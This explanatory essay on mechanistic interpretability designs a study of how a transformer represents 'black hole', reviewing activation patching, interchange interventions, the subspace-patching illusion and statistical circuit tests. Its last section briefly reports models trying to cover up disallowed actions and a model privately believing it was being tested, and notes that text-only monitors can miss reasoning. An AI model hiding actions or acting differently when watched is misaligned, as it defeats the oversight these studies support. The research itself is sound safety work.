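The model is a standard transformer whose tokenizer treats "black", "hole", "small" and "coffee" as single tokens. The main prompt is "The boundary of the black hole is the", which the model should continue with "event horizon". It should continue "The boundary of the small hole is the" with something like "rim". The researchers also put "black coffee" and "small coffee" into the same frame, because unrelated texts would not isolate the effect of pairing "black" with "hole". They write many such frames and set half of them aside until the end.

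### The parts and their tests

| What to identify | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that carry "black" to "hole" | Replace what they copy from "black" with what they copy from "small" | The same swap in equally many random heads of those layers |
| Query and key features behind that attention | Remove a feature from the keys at "black" and remeasure the attention | Removal of an equally strong, unrelated feature |
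| MLPs that combine the two words | Remove only what their output adds for the pair | The same removal for "black spoon" |
| Relay positions | Overwrite them with vectors from the "small hole" run | Vectors from another "black hole" prompt |
| Later heads that read the result | Replace what they copy from "hole" | Replacement of what they copy from "black" |

Each test needs to cover both single components and groups, because backup heads can hide the effect of removing any one component. If only general previous-token heads appear in the first row, the computation specific to black holes must happen elsewhere, probably in the MLPs.

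The MLP test is the hardest to get right, because disabling an MLP also removes what it does with each word separately. A gentler method replaces its output at "hole" with a prediction from the other three phrases:

$$m_{\text{additive}} = m_{\text{black coffee}} + m_{\text{small hole}} - m_{\text{small coffee}}$$

Here each *m* is the MLP's output at the noun. The replacement keeps what "black" and "hole" each contribute and drops whatever depends on having both. If the model no longer predicts "event horizon", it needed the part that was dropped. A nonlinear MLP produces some such part for any two words, so "black spoon" serves as a control, because the model can understand that phrase without a stored entry.

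Other phrases then test the explanation as a whole:

- **Reversed order.** "Hole black" contains the same words. If the MLPs still add the pair-specific part, they respond to the words regardless of order.
- **Rare and familiar phrases.** A white hole is a hypothetical object that nothing can enter, while "green hole" has no established meaning. If the MLPs look up stored concepts, the same heads should carry the adjective in all three phrases, but the MLPs should add little for "green hole".
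- **Longer spans.** Nothing stands between "black" and "hole", so relays within a name need a longer one, such as "active galactic nucleus". "Black, silent hole" adds distance without making the name longer. Relays can also come after the phrase, here at "is".
- **Unseen contexts.** The researchers fix their list of components and only then open the frames they set aside. These should include "a black hole in the council's budget", which has the right words in the right order but no astronomical object.

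The design also has to allow for the possibility that the model, like model B in the earlier toy example, combines the words only at the end of the prompt, here at the final "the". The additive replacement at "hole" would then change nothing, and the researchers would have to repeat the test at "the".

### Scoring an answer of several tokens

"Event horizon" is itself two tokens, and its probability is a product:

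$$P(\text{event horizon}) = P(\text{event}) \times P(\text{horizon} \mid \text{event})$$

Many studies avoid the problem by choosing single-token answers, as in the sentences about Mary and John. Scoring only the first token of a longer answer is tempting but can reverse the result. Suppose the researchers patch two different heads into the "small hole" prompt:

| Run | P(event) | P(horizon, given event) | P(event horizon) |
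|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Head A patched | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Head B patched | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Head A only makes the model more likely to write something like "event venue". It doesn't make the full answer any more likely, but it looks twice as important as head B if we judge them by the first token alone.

Measuring only the second token is no better, because the model can often complete a phrase once it has read the beginning. When Gong and colleagues gave their five models the original prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept in 89.9% of cases. The patched head may therefore have contributed nothing to a high probability for "horizon" after "event".

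The researchers should score the whole answer and report both factors, the probability of "event" and the probability of "horizon" given "event". They also have to leave the patch in place while the model reads "event", or the second factor will partly reflect the unpatched model. Comparing the same answer across runs is safer than comparing "event horizon" with "rim", because a longer answer's probability is a product of more factors. Comparing "event horizon" with "event venue" is also useful, since the first factor cancels and only the difference in the second token remains.

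### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

The tests so far show whether a part matters. Causal abstraction sets a higher standard by requiring researchers to write down the algorithm they think the model follows, then check that the model behaves like that algorithm under intervention. For "black hole", the algorithm could use the same variables as the earlier toy models: *B* for "black", *H* for "hole" and *C* for the pair, with the answer depending on *C*.

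An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test a prediction. Researchers copy the value of the part of the network that they think holds *C* from a run on a source prompt into a run on a base prompt, and they make the same change to *C* in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

The choice of swaps determines what a high score means. Suppose the researchers patch a few directions at the noun's position:

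| Base prompt | Source prompt | Answer if the directions hold *C* | Answer if they hold only "black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| small hole | black hole | event horizon | event horizon |
| small hole | black coffee | rim | event horizon |
| small coffee | black hole | event horizon | as for "black coffee" |

Both explanations could score 100% with only the first kind of swap. Wu, Geiger and colleagues accordingly say in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that a perfect score makes the algorithm a faithful explanation under the interventions performed. The score does not show that the explanation holds under other interventions.

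The researchers' results show why they need to patch groups of heads. In GPT-2 small's name-copying task, they looked for information about which name comes first. The full attention output of layer 8 reached an IIA of about 48%, but every head in that layer scored 0% by itself, and the two most important heads together stayed below 20%. However, IIA counts only changed answers, so a head that moves the model halfway to a different answer also scores zero.

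To find the right directions, researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS). Méloux and colleagues explain that it uses gradient descent instead of testing candidates one by one. DAS can find a variable spread over many neurons, but a successful match is weaker evidence when the search has more freedom. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a perfect match always exists if the mapping between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complex. In experiments, nonlinear mappings reached an IIA above 80% even in untrained, randomly initialised models.

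Restricting the search to linear mappings avoids this problem but could miss anything the model stores nonlinearly. A study of "black hole" should at least run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the search finds *C* there too, its result is not evidence of how the trained model represents black holes.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Even a linear search can create the variable it claims to find. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input *x* through three hidden units:

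$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

If we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units, the hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have transferred the input, but it didn't change the third unit, which carries the input to the output. It used the variation in the first unit to activate the dormant pathway through the second.

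Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find two directions for name order, one in the residual stream and one in the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The table shows the average share of the model's preference for the right name that each patch removed, where a share above 100% means the preference reversed.

| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
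|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the entire MLP slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. For that direction, "later computation" means the three name mover heads. The team found a stronger misleading direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

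This could also explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits work in layers where tracing does not find the fact. Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME edits with a one-dimensional intervention in a range of GPT-2 XL's layers, and its effect almost vanished when they removed the disconnected part. So an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

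Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" because they consider these pathways ordinary facts about the geometry of representations. They also argue that the test would reject good explanations. As an example, they keep only the readable part of the third unit's direction in the toy network, and the output moves from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. It falls short only because they leave the remaining direction at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, and the output then reaches 5. The output for the misleading direction also reaches 5, so the toy network doesn't show whether the test works.

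Their objection to the evidence is better. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they would call that a failure to find anything. They also point out that, under the graded score, a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half the preference. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often have several components with the same role, and that three components of this strength would reliably change the answer. For a concept that many heads help to build, the graded score is more informative, but researchers should report both that score and how often the answer changes.

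Wu, Geiger and colleagues also criticise an experiment that trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, because such a direction may only encode "return the other prompt's answer". The criticism of those patches is fair, but it does not affect the comparison with ROME.

Later work has focused less on the word "illusion" and more on when an intervention produces vectors that the model would never produce itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless cases from those that activate hidden pathways. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), the earlier paper found that such vectors are common across patching, DAS and sparse autoencoders, but its remedy reduces them overall without targeting the harmful ones. The 2026 paper adds to real models known pathways that have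 no effect on ordinary prompts, so that researchers can check whether a detector flags the interventions that activate them.

The additive replacement in the "black hole" study carries this risk because it may be unlike any output the MLP normally produces. The researchers should compare it with natural outputs and check that patching the whole residual stream at "hole" gives results consistent with patching the directions they found. Makelov and colleagues likewise recommend testing a direction by more than its effect on the answer, and searching for directions in the residual stream because every update at a position passes through it.

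### Formal tests of a circuit

Once the researchers have a list of parts and connections, they need to know whether it is sufficient, necessary and free of extras. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these requirements into statistical tests. Three are strict:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
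- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path.

They applied the tests to two circuits built into models by hand and four that researchers had discovered:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
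|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Copying the right name (Mary and John) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, while the other discovered circuits come from much smaller models. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the year circuit and a fifth of those in the name circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

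Two more lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, the name and year circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a random circuit can fail by missing one essential edge. In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model.

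Necessity tests can also give strange results. For names and years, removing the whole model did less damage than removing just the circuit when removal meant substituting values from a corrupted prompt, but not when it meant setting them to zero. Researchers should therefore test a "black hole" circuit with both kinds of removal, and test its selected edges at each token instead of whole components.

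Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no difference, which is more likely with a small sample. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real failures. By contrast, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that its transfer test could reliably detect only accuracy differences of at least 0.013–0.026, depending on the model. If the researchers find that "black hole" and "white hole" use interchangeable circuits, they should state a similar limit.

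### Whether the account is worth its cost

All this work would explain one phrase in one model, and large interpretability teams have been moving away from such projects. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect the safe development of advanced AI. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, and now prioritizes research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

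Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Models have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what the model was representing when it acted.

Tools that put activations into words can help an auditor without identifying a circuit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which the team used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the team checked the tool's findings with independent methods. An auditor looking for such cases has little need to know which attention heads combined "being" and "tested".

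The best recent case for continuing mechanistic work is that it may be easier than people thought. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread the classic evidence for networks packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were when the model had later improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data. Cammarata concludes that researchers can study neurons directly, with AI agents running many experiments, instead of first training a second model to untangle them.

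Some evidence from language models supports this too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises related work by Cammarata's company, Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. The post also recalls that one original aim of the field was to anticipate problems in future models before anyone observes them. Knowledge of the mechanism is better suited to that aim than a tool that describes one activation at a time.

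Readable neurons would help most with the MLP step, which the studies of names and idioms left largely unexplained. But even after finding a neuron that responds only to black holes, researchers would still need to work out which heads supply it with information about "black" and whether the model needs that neuron.

Barez and colleagues distinguish the pragmatic and ambitious approaches by their goals, and a monitor for prompt injection clearly belongs to the pragmatic one. A few complete accounts could still be worth the effort, because researchers have no reliable way to check the tools that take less work. If they knew where and how a model forms *black hole*, they could check whether each tool finds the concept there, and whether it also reports the concept in prompts where the model never forms it.
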